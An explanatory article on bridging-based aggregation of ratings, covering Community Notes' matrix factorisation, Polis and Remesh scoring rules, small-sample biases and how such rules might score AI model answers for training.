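# Judging AI outputs by agreement between raters who usually disagree

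## What does it mean to accept a rating only when opponents agree?

Bridging is a way of combining many people's ratings so that an item scores well only if people who usually disagree both approve of it. The item can be anything people rate, such as a fact-checking note, a proposal in a public consultation, or an AI model's answer to a question. Most people who know the method know it from Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts. More recently, researchers have tried it on AI models, whose developers rely heavily on human ratings and mostly combine them by averaging or counting votes.

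### How people rate AI answers

Developers collect ratings to compare models and to train them. They usually train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge many answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements as a single number, and the developer adjusts the AI model so that its answers score higher. Any distortion in how the judgements are reduced to one number therefore carries over into the AI model's behaviour.

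One common format is the approval scale. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on five steps from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and converted the steps to numbers from 0 to 1. A group's approval score for an answer is the average of its raters' numbers. The other common format is the pairwise choice, where a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) reprints two such comparisons between summaries of online posts, with 22 votes in each. All 22 raters preferred the same summary in one, while the vote was 11 to 11 in the other, which was about where to go on an American road trip.

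Averaging makes sense if all the raters are trying to judge the same quality and each makes their own mistakes. The mistakes cancel, and the mean gets closer to the truth as more people rate. A majority vote does the same thing more crudely, and according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024) it is the standard way to combine several raters' labels in training data. The usual statistical model of pairwise choices makes a similar implicit assumption, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), that all raters share one underlying set of preferences.

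Raters often disagree because they have different preferences, so there is no error for an average to remove. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives everyday examples, such as a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Pooling such choices is in effect a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that it is a Borda count, which ranks each option by how often voters place it above the alternatives. The larger group of voters has more influence, and the resulting score doesn't show whether the vote was close. In the experiments of *Diverging Preferences*, the gap between reward models' scores for two answers was about as large when the raters had split as when they had agreed.

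Forcing raters to pick one answer also hides which others they would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three AI answers separately, with three people per prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority, so keeping only the winner would discard an answer most raters had accepted. That percentage may reflect chance, because participants accepted about 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce a figure of roughly 80%. But the problem doesn't depend on the percentage. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Whichever answer loses the vote is still defensible, but a single winning score makes it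 look the same as a wrong one.

### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose 100 people rate two AI answers, X and Y, to a question about gun control. Seventy of them share one position on gun control (side A), and the other thirty share an opposing one (side B).

| | Approval on side A (70 raters) | Approval on side B (30 raters) | Average over all 100 | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
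| Answer X | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Answer Y | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

X wins on the overall average. A majority vote on each answer doesn't separate them, since both pass. Y wins easily if each answer is instead scored by its approval from whichever side likes it less.

If 30 raters come from side A and 70 from side B instead, and nobody changes their mind, the average for X drops to 0.41 while Y stays at about 0.61. The two answers swap ranks when side A makes up roughly 59% of the raters, so the ranking depends on who signed up, even though the answers are the same. The figures in the last column are the same for any mix of raters, provided there are enough on each side to measure.

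Very different patterns of opinion can also produce an identical overall average. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, illustrates this with the same 70/30 split. An overall approval of 0.60 could mean that 86% of the larger group approves and nobody in the smaller group does, or that only 43% of the larger group approves and everybody in the smaller group does.

If Y is chosen, about eight fewer people in the hundred approve of the result. Approval falls by 28 points on side A and rises by 40 on side B. Someone who thinks of ratings as votes will ask why 30 people should be able to block what 69 people like. That complaint is weak if the 70/30 split is an accident of who joined a rating platform, but serious if the split mirrors the population that will use the model. In the second case, any reply has to justify the filter by its purpose.

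### Where the idea comes from

The name "bridging-based ranking" comes from Aviv Ovadya, who studied online platforms as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. He used it in a February 2022 blog post, the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), and expanded the post into a report that May, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022). Social media feeds mostly rank posts by how much attention they are likely to attract, and quarrels attract a lot. The report proposes favouring posts that get positive reactions from opposed audiences. In its example of a green party and a blue party, the top post in a green user's feed is the only one that members of both parties liked, even though no green member wrote it.

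*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the first use of this practice to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012, before it was called "bridging". *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes the goal of bridging from what systems compute. The goal is more understanding and trust across divides, which is hard to measure. Systems compute a stand-in called "diverse approval", meaning approval of the same item by people who usually disagree. An item with high diverse approval may not advance the goal. Puppy videos, for example, score very well but do nothing for political debate.

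Community Notes is the largest working example. Contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate those notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. When the pilot started in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its raters to find it helpful. A pool with 84% of its raters on one side could meet that bar without any support from the other, and contributors did tend to favour notes by ideological allies. The platform switched to a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). The algorithm infers who tends to disagree with whom from past ratings, without contributors declaring a party, and a note appears in public only if people who tend to disagree both find it helpful. About 10% of notes meet this requirement,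 according to *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of the system across languages. Meta now uses a bridging algorithm for its own version.

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, applies the idea to opinions. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software sorts participants into two to five clusters by how similarly they vote, and most prominently displays the statements that win agreement in all the clusters. A Polis consultation informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing. On a related platform, Remesh, the organisers usually name the groups in advance. Konya and colleagues used Remesh in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to produce joint statements that had at least 84% agreement on each side. The early Birdwatch rule also used 84%, but requiring that level from each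 side separately is much stricter.

### What the filter is for

People want three things from a rule that accepts a rating only when opponents agree: accuracy, legitimacy in the eyes of both sides, and common ground. An item can have one of these without the others.

In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team behind the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues argue that partisan bias pulls opponents in opposite directions, so whatever they still agree on is probably based partly on the facts. Their typical example is a note explaining that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, which even bitter opponents can accept. Outside research gives this argument some support. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites studies confirming that the algorithm selects high-quality notes, although nearly all of that work stops at the moment a note first goes up.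 Bertani and colleagues directly compared notes from before and after the switch to bridging, asking ten independent evaluators to judge 80 of each. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but with so few notes the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

The argument also fails when opponents share a mistake. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against some minority, held by people on both the left and the right. The opposite failure can also occur, when a claim is verifiably true but so contentious that no note about it ever gets support from both sides.

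A source has legitimacy if both sides accept it as fair. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, argues in the same interview that a correct note is of little use if readers dismiss it as biased, and that showing it may reduce trust in the whole system. Stray and colleagues treat legitimacy and trust as the purpose of political neutrality in AI, and they restrict their test to disputes over values. They would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. It seems right to insist on that restriction, because when one side is wrong about a fact, an answer that wins its approval may have to be wrong or evasive.

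Finding common ground means finding statements that opponents would both endorse, which is the purpose of Polis. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that vaguer statements did not attract broader support in two large public discussions. It measures a statement's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about what the statement permits in concrete cases. If anything, vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is mild reassurance that opponents can agree on more than platitudes, since the raters were language models and the check against human raters covered only university speech rules.

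A more basic objection is that some divides should stay open. Clyde (2022) attacked the proposal on democratic grounds within two weeks of Ovadya's blog post, in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that conflict may sometimes drive social change.

The evidence on accuracy from Community Notes is probably the hardest to apply to AI answers. A note is a short claim with a source that anybody can look up, whereas an answer about gun control mixes facts with emphasis and tone, and two opponents may approve of it because it is polite.

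### No agreement is not a rejection

Community Notes separates agreement that a note is bad from a lack of agreement, which a single score would merge. If raters from across the spectrum agree that a note is bad, it becomes "Not Helpful". If agreement is missing, the note stays at "Needs More Ratings", whether because the sides disagree about it, because hardly anyone has rated it, or because all its raters came from one side. The last case can be permanent, since a small language community may never have raters from both camps, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the system's rating data.

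This is acceptable for the platform X, because a post can appear without a note when raters don't agree, but an AI model usually has to give some reply. If a developer records "no agreement" as a zero, training will steer the model away from answers that nobody has judged bad. Using the lower side's approval as the score doesn't solve this by itself. Answer X in the example scores 0.20, but so would an answer that only 20% of each side approved of, even though the first is one side's favourite and the second is unpopular with both. It is worth keeping both sides' figures next to the combined score.

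Whoever computes the score needs to know the balance of viewpoints in the rater pool (everyone whose ratings enter the calculation), because otherwise broad approval may just be the approval of one large side. The divisions between raters need to be stable enough that "people who usually disagree" refers to real groups, and few enough that a score built on one division doesn't miss another. Raters also need to judge independently, without copying, coordinating, guessing the result or relying on the same source. Community Notes itself makes independence harder to maintain by requiring newcomers to earn the right to write notes through ratings that match the eventual consensus.

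## How is agreement scored when the opposing groups are known?

Scoring is simplest when each rater's side is already known, either because the raters stated their position or because the organisers assigned them to groups. Each item then has two approval scores, s1 and s2, one from each side. There are three common ways to rank items by these scores.

- The minimum, min(s1, s2), is the approval from whichever side likes the item less. Remesh ranks statements this way.
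- The product, s1 × s2, is the Polis score.
- Maximum equal approval, which Stray and colleagues propose as a definition of political neutrality, takes two steps. Keep only the items on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of those, pick the item with the smallest gap, |s1 − s2|.

Without the frontier step, an answer with approval of 0.10 from both sides would rank above one with 0.70 and 0.69, because the first has no gap.

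The rules can disagree completely. Take three answers, P, Q and R:

| | s1 | s2 | Minimum | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 | **0.15** |
| R | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.43** | 0.50 |

All three are on the frontier, since swapping any one for another pleases one side and displeases the other. P has the highest minimum, Q the smallest gap and R the highest product. R's product is higher than P's because the product depends on proportional changes, and going from P to R raises s1 by 36% and lowers s2 by only 10%. The minimum does not reflect the rise in s1.

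Minimising the gap between the two sides' scores can reject an answer that scores much higher with one side and only slightly lower with the other. Under this rule, an answer at (0.40, 0.42) beats one at (0.80, 0.41). For a pass mark, the minimum is the easiest rule to defend, because a minimum of 0.60 means that each side scored the answer at least 0.60. A product of 0.36 could come from 0.60 on both sides, or from 1.00 on one and 0.36 on the other.

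With more than two groups, the minimum is the lowest approval in any group, as Konya and colleagues define it. Adding a group can lower an item's minimum but never raise it. The product multiplies the approval of every group, so it shrinks as the number of groups grows. If every group's approval is 0.80, the product is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. This doesn't affect rankings within one consultation, but it makes a fixed pass mark harder to reach with each extra group. Maximum equal approval needs a new measure of imbalance, because a single difference compares only two groups. Stray and colleagues leave that choice open, and one candidate is the gap between the most and least approving groups.

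### When the rules pick the same item

Suppose the frontier contains an item E with equal approval from both sides, say 0.60 each. E has the smallest possible gap, zero. It also has the highest minimum, because an item with a higher minimum would have to score above 0.60 on both sides, and then E would not be on the frontier. Choosing by highest minimum and choosing by smallest gap therefore pick the same item whenever the frontier includes an equal-approval item.

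Stray and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee such an item exists. The frontier must be continuous, and for each side it must include at least one answer which that side likes better than the other side does. A continuous line between these two kinds of answer has to cross a point where s1 = s2. They expect the frontier for text to be close to continuous, because an answer can be changed in many small ways that each shift approval slightly. The guarantee doesn't extend to three sides. If every available answer gets zero approval from one of the three, the frontier can be continuous without containing any answer that all three like equally.

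Having E on the list does not guarantee that the product will pick it. R still wins, with a product of 0.43 to E's 0.36. The product is certain to pick E only if no item gets enough approval from one side to outweigh the loss on the other. This holds if no item's total, s1 + s2, is above E's total of 1.20, but R's total is 1.40.

An actual test compares only a few answers, which may not include one like E. Stray and colleagues compared eight kinds of answer on each of 20 issues and found that scoring by the minimum instead of the gap changed the tally of winners by one issue. They attribute this largely to one kind of answer that scored almost equally on both sides on nearly every issue, so the two rules could pick different winners more often with another set of answers.

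Their case for equality comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on would have no reason to favour either. They accept that some evaluators may instead want approval in proportion to each side's size.

### Scoring across many divisions at once

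All of these rules start from one fixed division of the raters. Blair and colleagues, whose group includes the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, regard this as the weakness of both Polis and Remesh, because a single division can miss others that matter. Their alternative treats every item as a division of its own, between the people who approved it and the people who didn't. To score item x, take some item y and measure the approval of x among y's approvers (a1) and among everyone else (a2). Combine the two rates with a rule b, which may also depend on w, the share of people who approved y. Then repeat this for all m items and average:

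B(x) = (1/m) × Σ b(a1, a2; w), summed over every item y.

In their example with six voters, voters 1 to 4 approve x, and voters 1 and 5 approve y. We can divide the voters by whether they approve y. One of the two who approve y also approves x (0.50), and so do three of the four who don't approve y (0.75). The score for x is then 0.50 using the minimum of these two rates and 0.375 using their product.

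Blair and colleagues prove that a score has the averaged form above exactly when it satisfies three axioms. Additivity requires the score over two merged lists of items to be the average of the two lists' scores, weighted by length. Anonymity requires that the score not depend on which voter is which. Homogeneity requires that the score stay the same when every voter is duplicated the same number of times. Anonymity and homogeneity are hard to object to, but additivity gives every item equal weight in defining the divisions. Ten near-identical comments about parking would together count ten times as much as one about abortion. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the items being a fair guide to how opinion splits, and suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments.

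They also show that the minimum and the product reflect different ideas of how support should be spread fairly. If 60 people in the earlier population of 70 and 30 approve of an item, the minimum is highest when 60% of each group approves, which is 42 people and 18. The product is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller. The product is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 when 60% of each group approves. They call the first ideal proportionality and the second connectivity. Connectivity counts the pairs of approvers with one person from each group, and equal numbers give the most pairs.

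They derive a rule for each ideal from further axioms. For connectivity, the rule is "pairwise disagreement", b = 4 × a1w × a2(1 − w). It is the only rule, up to a constant, that ranks items as Polis does within any one division, quadruples when approval doubles in both groups, and ignores how the disapproving voters are distributed between the groups. The plain product, a1 × a2, lacks the last property. With 30 approvers in each group, it gives 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members, but 0.36 if they have 50 each. Averaged over all divisions, pairwise disagreement is close to a literal reading of "approved by people who usually disagree". It counts how often each pair of people who approved an item voted differently on everything else, and adds up the counts.

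On the proportionality side they derive the family of p-means, b = (w·a1^p + (1 − w)·a2^p)^(1/p), where p runs from 1 down to minus infinity. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average over all raters, and at minus infinity it is the minimum. With the same 70/30 split, gun control answer X (0.90 and 0.20) beats answer Y (0.62 and 0.60) on the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean, Y wins by 0.61 to 0.57.

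Every p-mean except the minimum depends on w, which is a reason to use the minimum when the sides are known and their sizes reflect only who happened to be recruited. Averaging over many divisions is useful when no single division is obviously the right one, but it requires people to rate many of the same items, which rarely happens in AI evaluations. However, the definition does not require x to be one of the items that create the divisions, so an evaluator could ask raters for their views on a dozen issues and score each AI answer across those twelve splits.

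### Who counts as a side

The choice of groups can change a result more than the choice of formula. Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party or ideology, because people's views don't always follow either one. For each issue they looked for a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and used the answer to place each participant on one side. Each participant answered four of these questions, and most gave a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the left-right divide.

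Grouping by party when the issue doesn't follow party lines makes one-sided answers look acceptable. For example, an answer on the death penalty might have approval of 0.90 among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, which makes its minimum approval 0.30. If 55% of one party and 45% of the other support the death penalty, approval by party is 0.63 and 0.57. The minimum rises to 0.57 even though nobody's opinion has changed.

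Demographic categories suit conflicts where identity defines the sides. Konya and colleagues worked with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They expected unequal turnout and didn't want to turn anyone away, so they scored each statement by its lowest agreement in any group, which gave every group the same influence whatever its size. But they found that if segments by age, gender or religiosity are added, a statement that bridges the main divide can fail because of low agreement in one small subgroup. That agreement figure may also be wrong, because participants vote on only some of the statements and software predicts their other votes. They therefore also accepted statements that did well on a second method, which infers the sides from the votes.

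Polis needs no such categories, because it clusters participants by their votes. To do this, it fills in each missing vote with the average for that comment and places participants on a two-dimensional map. The score depends on where the cluster boundaries fall. Blair and colleagues tested this on ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, came first on both of Blair and colleagues' own scores but 11th under Polis-style clustering.

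They then hid some of the votes to test how well each score recovered its own full-data ranking. The Polis score became unreliable when fewer than half the votes were visible. When they also imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show people, the score's ranking at low visibility was negatively correlated with its full-data ranking. Their own scores remained reliable. The difference matters in practice because the typical Polis dataset they looked at contains only about 15% of the possible votes. But the tests don't show that the product is a worse formula than the minimum, because the Polis score also used different groups from the others.

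It is harder to decide which positions should count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest that if there is room for k sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have a side that represents it. With five sides, the threshold is a fifth of the population. This rule makes the decision explicit, but somebody still has to choose k.

### Small samples and pass marks

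In practice s1 and s2 are estimates, often from very few raters, and their errors lower the minimum on average. Suppose each side's true approval rate for an answer is 0.60, and nine raters from each side vote yes or no. The standard error of each side's score is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 9), or about 0.16. The minimum is whichever score happens to be lower, so on average it falls below 0.60. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected shortfall is the standard error divided by √π, about 0.09, and the expected minimum is about 0.51. With 93 raters a side, the standard error drops to about 0.05 and the expected minimum rises to about 0.57.

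Both sample sizes are realistic. Stray and colleagues collected 29,736 readings of 1,600 answers, or about nine raters per side for each answer if the sides were equal. They chose winners after combining the ten prompts on each issue, which gives about 93 readings per side for each kind of answer. Their five-step scale also helps because ratings on it usually vary less than yes/no votes. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, nine raters per side give an expected minimum of about 0.54.

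Now add a pass mark of 0.60 on each side, again with yes/no votes:

| True approval on the two sides | Chance of passing, 9 raters a side | Chance of passing, 93 raters a side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 23% | 28% |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 53% | 97% |
| 0.90 and 0.45 | 16% | under 1% |

With nine raters a side, an answer that 70% of each side approves of fails almost half the time, while an answer that one side doesn't like passes about one time in six. Lowering the pass mark would accept more of the good answers but also more of the one-sided ones. Adding raters reduces both errors. A sensible rule is to accept an answer only if the lower end of each side's confidence interval is above a modest threshold. For an observed approval of 60% to be above 50% with 95% confidence (one-sided), each side needs about 65 raters. An answer that falls short with nine should get more ratings, since so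 few votes can't show that a side disapproves. These figures assume that raters judge independently, and correlated judgments would raise them.

The bias reverses when an evaluator picks the best of several answers. If eight answers all have true approval of 0.60 on both sides, and nine raters from each side vote on each answer, the highest observed minimum averages about 0.70. The winner's score is partly due to luck, so its published score should come from new raters.

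The other rules have different problems with small samples. The gap is biased upwards. With nine raters a side, the measured gap averages about 0.18 even when the two sides agree exactly. The product has no such bias if the two sides' errors are independent, but it is still noisy. Polis adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval to every group, so a group with a single yes vote gets an approval rate of 0.67 instead of 1.00. This prevents absurd scores in tiny groups but doesn't make up for having too few raters.

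### Do these rules reward vagueness?

The easiest way to please two opposed sides may be to say nothing definite. A possible example comes from a Polis consultation on Seattle's $15 minimum wage, whose votes Blair and colleagues rescored. The top comment by pairwise disagreement called the policy a good if imperfect start on income inequality. 72% of those who voted on it approved, but it is hard to say what it commits anyone to. When Blair and colleagues averaged the minimum over all divisions, the top comment was the firmer statement that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage.

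Dong and colleagues' evidence that vaguer statements don't attract broader support comes mainly from four Polis datasets, one from Taiwan's consultation on Uber and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy. Their ambiguity score is the average disagreement among simulated raters across a set of concrete cases. Disagreement on a case is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of judgements that the statement permits it. This is 0 when the raters all agree and 1 when they split evenly. The bridging score is the lower of a statement's approval rates in the two Polis groups. Dong and colleagues kept only statements that at least 20% of each group had responded to, which left 63 to 133 per dataset.

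Ambiguity had no significant linear correlation with bridging in any of the four datasets. In the energy dataset, the rank correlation was negative, between −0.14 and −0.30 depending on the participation cut-off, so vaguer statements tended to bridge slightly less. Changing the cut-off produced no stable positive link in any of them.

This is evidence against a strong reward for vagueness, but the test could have missed a weak one. With 63 statements, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from zero. The ambiguity measure is also rough. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.48 in the one domain checked, which would make a real link look roughly half its size. The simulated raters also read machine translations of the Taiwanese and Austrian statements.

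Dong and colleagues found that vagueness weakens strong agreement in a test closer to AI evaluation, because the statements were written by an AI system, the Habermas Machine, which drafts positions that a small group of people might all endorse. They looked at British groups that included at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal under discussion. Vaguer statements drew less strong agreement and more slight agreement or neutrality, rather than more opposition. A graded scale penalises this loss of strong agreement, whereas a yes/no vote counts a lukewarm yes the same as an enthusiastic one, so an evaluator worried about vague answers should prefer the graded scale.

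The people who wrote the Polis statements were not trying to maximise a bridging score. Training a model on such a score would reinforce any wording that raises it, so if vague wording helps even slightly, the model could learn to use it more.

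## How can opposing viewpoints be inferred from the ratings alone?

Community Notes infers its raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without asking which side they are on. The ratings form a very large, mostly empty table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Matrix factorisation estimates a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note that together reproduce the ratings as closely as possible. The technique became famous through the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. Community Notes uses it to estimate the effect of personal viewpoint and subtract it, rather than to find what suits each person, as a film service would.

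### The four parts of a rating

A rating counts as 1 if the rater finds the note helpful, 0.5 if somewhat helpful and 0 if not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm while working at Twitter, as X was called at the time. They predict the rating that rater u gives note n as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- The global constant, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
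- The rater intercept, iᵤ, is higher for lenient raters and lower for strict ones.
- The rater factor, fᵤ, and the item factor, fₙ, are positions on a line. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- The item intercept, iₙ, is the approval that remains after all of this, and Community Notes uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

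Suppose μ is 0.50, and a note has a factor of 0.60 and an intercept of −0.10. For a slightly lenient rater (0.05) with a factor of 0.70, the predicted rating is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.42 = 0.87. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.70, it is 0.03. Raters at one end strongly approve of the note, yet its score, the intercept, is below zero because their viewpoint already accounts for their approval.

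The two ends of the line emerge from the ratings because people who agree about some notes tend to agree about others. Nobody labels the ends, and swapping them would leave every prediction unchanged. Wojcik and colleagues used a single line because adding a second lowered the error on held-back ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. X still uses one, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), even though its raters may disagree along more than one axis.

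### Why the intercepts cost more

The computer chooses all these numbers together by making the following total as small as possible, where r is the actual rating:

Σ [ (r − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²) ]

The sum runs over every rating in the table. The squared difference measures how far each prediction is from the actual rating. The other two terms are the regularisation, a penalty that grows with the size of the hidden numbers. Some penalty is necessary because the data are sparse. In the early Birdwatch data, the median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight, so without one, many different sets of numbers would have fitted about equally well.

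The matrix factorisation in Community Notes uses a squared-error loss, as described by Wojcik and colleagues and by Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes. Some descriptions give a logistic loss instead, which is more usual for yes/no outcomes. The confusion probably comes from a separate model that does use logistic regression. According to X's documentation of March 2025, this model predicts whether a note that has just qualified as Helpful will soon lose that status. If the model predicts that it will, the system holds the note back for up to 180 minutes to gather more ratings, but matrix factorisation still decides the note's final status.

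The method is a bridging method because its penalty on the intercepts is five times its penalty on the factors. Suppose a note's raters all come from one end of the line, with factors of 0.71, and all find the note helpful. If the constant μ is 0.50 and the raters are neither lenient nor strict, each rating is 0.50 higher than μ, and the model has to divide that 0.50 among the note's intercept, the factor product and a small leftover error e.

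At the minimum, the intercept equals e/0.15, or 6.7 times e. The item factor equals 0.71e/0.03, which makes the product of the two factors 16.7 times e. Since e, the intercept and the product must add up to 0.50, e is about 0.02, the product is 0.34 and the intercept is only 0.14. If both penalties were 0.03, the intercept would be 0.33. Because the penalty on the intercept is heavier, the model attributes ratings to shared viewpoint wherever it can. Adding another thousand raters from the same end of the line would barely change the result.

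Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance deliberately. They thought it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one, since a bad note could damage both the community and the company's reputation.

### Four raters and three notes

Four raters rate three notes. Raters A1 and A2 are on one side, and B1 and B2 are on the other.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1, liked by one side | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
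| Note 2, liked by both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Note 3, disliked by both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

To keep the arithmetic short, we fix μ at 0.50, the rater intercepts at zero, and the rater factors at 0.71 for side A and −0.71 for side B, which leaves two unknowns for each note.

Side A's ratings of Note 1 are 0.50 above the constant, and side B's are 0.50 below it. Raising the note's intercept would improve the predictions for side A and worsen those for side B by the same amount, so the intercept stays at zero. An item factor can improve the predictions for both sides at once. The best value minimises (0.50 − 0.71f)² + 0.03f², which gives f = 0.67 and predictions of 0.97 for side A and 0.03 for side B.

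For Note 2, every rating is 0.50 above the constant. A nonzero factor would improve the fit for one side but worsen it for the other, so the factor stays at zero and only the intercept changes. The best intercept minimises (0.50 − i)² + 0.15i², which gives i = 0.50/1.15, or 0.43. By symmetry, the intercept for Note 3 is −0.43.

| | Item factor | Item intercept | Status under the 2022 thresholds |
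|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | Needs More Ratings |
| Note 2 | 0.00 | 0.43 | Helpful |
| Note 3 | 0.00 | −0.43 | Not Helpful |

A real note would need at least five ratings to get either of the last two labels. The real algorithm also estimates μ and the raters' numbers. Estimating them here with the same penalties gives intercepts of about 0.09, 0.61 and −0.25. These differ from the simple version's because the penalty shrinks μ from 0.50 to about 0.15, and the other intercepts make up the difference. The notes keep the same order and statuses. The size of an intercept depends on the penalties and on the rest of the table, so a score of 0.40 has no fixed meaning outside the system that produced it.

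With two raters on each side, a plain average would have ranked the notes in the same order. The method does something different when the rater pool is lopsided. Keep the same simplifying assumptions and give one note ten ratings:

| Ten ratings of one note | Average | Item intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from side A, all helpful | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 9 from side A helpful, 1 from side B not helpful | 0.90 | 0.04 |
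| 9 from side A and 1 from side B, all helpful | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 8 from side A and 2 from side B, all helpful | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 5 from each side, all helpful | 1.00 | 0.43 |

All five notes would have passed Birdwatch's original test of 84% helpful ratings, but only the last two reach an intercept of 0.40. The model doesn't need equal numbers from the two sides, but it does need some raters from the scarcer side, and each of them has a lot of influence. With a single rater from side B, the score is either 0.36 or 0.04, depending on that rater's verdict. If the model has placed that rater on the wrong side, the score will be badly wrong.

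### From a score to a status

In the 2022 version, the algorithm labeled a note Helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40, Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or less, and Needs More Ratings if it was in between. It assigned these labels in two passes. It first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had given fewer than ten, fitted the model, and gave each remaining note a provisional label. It then removed raters with a poor record and fitted the model again.

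At least 66% of a rater's early ratings had to match the provisional labels. A rating counted as early if it was among a note's first five and came within 48 hours of the note's creation. At that point the note had no label and Twitter had not published the other ratings, so raters could not meet the threshold by copying the outcome. Raters who had written notes also needed at least five helpful notes for every unhelpful one. Together these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. However, the filters only keep or exclude raters and do not weight those they keep. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives every rater equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

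The intercept threshold for Helpful is still typically 0.40, according to Selvam and colleagues, and a note that has reached it keeps its status until its intercept falls below 0.39. A note still needs at least five ratings. Under the rules of March 2025, a newly qualifying note now waits at least 30 minutes before it appears.

The rule for Not Helpful has changed more. The main threshold is now −0.05 − 0.8 × |fₙ|, so it depends on how one-sided the note is. A note with a factor of zero needs an intercept below −0.05, but a note with a factor of 0.50 needs one below −0.45. A divisive note is therefore much less likely to be marked Not Helpful when the model can explain its low ratings by viewpoint. There is now also a more direct rule, similar to those for known groups. It divides raters by the sign of their factor and requires at least three on each side. A note becomes Not Helpful if its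 average rating is 0.4 or less on both sides and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) explains that a note appears beneath the original post in the timeline once it reaches Helpful status. Selvam and colleagues report that only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes in the data up to January 2025 had this status, while 4.0% were Not Helpful and 88.1% were at Needs More Ratings, although 59.7% of the 126.9 million individual ratings were "helpful". X publishes these ratings and the code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, which is rarely possible with the ratings that AI developers collect.

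### The evidence behind the design

In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand studied who rated what in the Birdwatch pilot. As Wojcik and colleagues summarise the findings, contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political perspective and pass over content from their own. A left-leaning note would therefore attract mostly right-leaning raters, who tended to favour their own side and would mark the note down, making its average rating too low. Estimating each rater's viewpoint is one way to correct for this without controlling who rates what.

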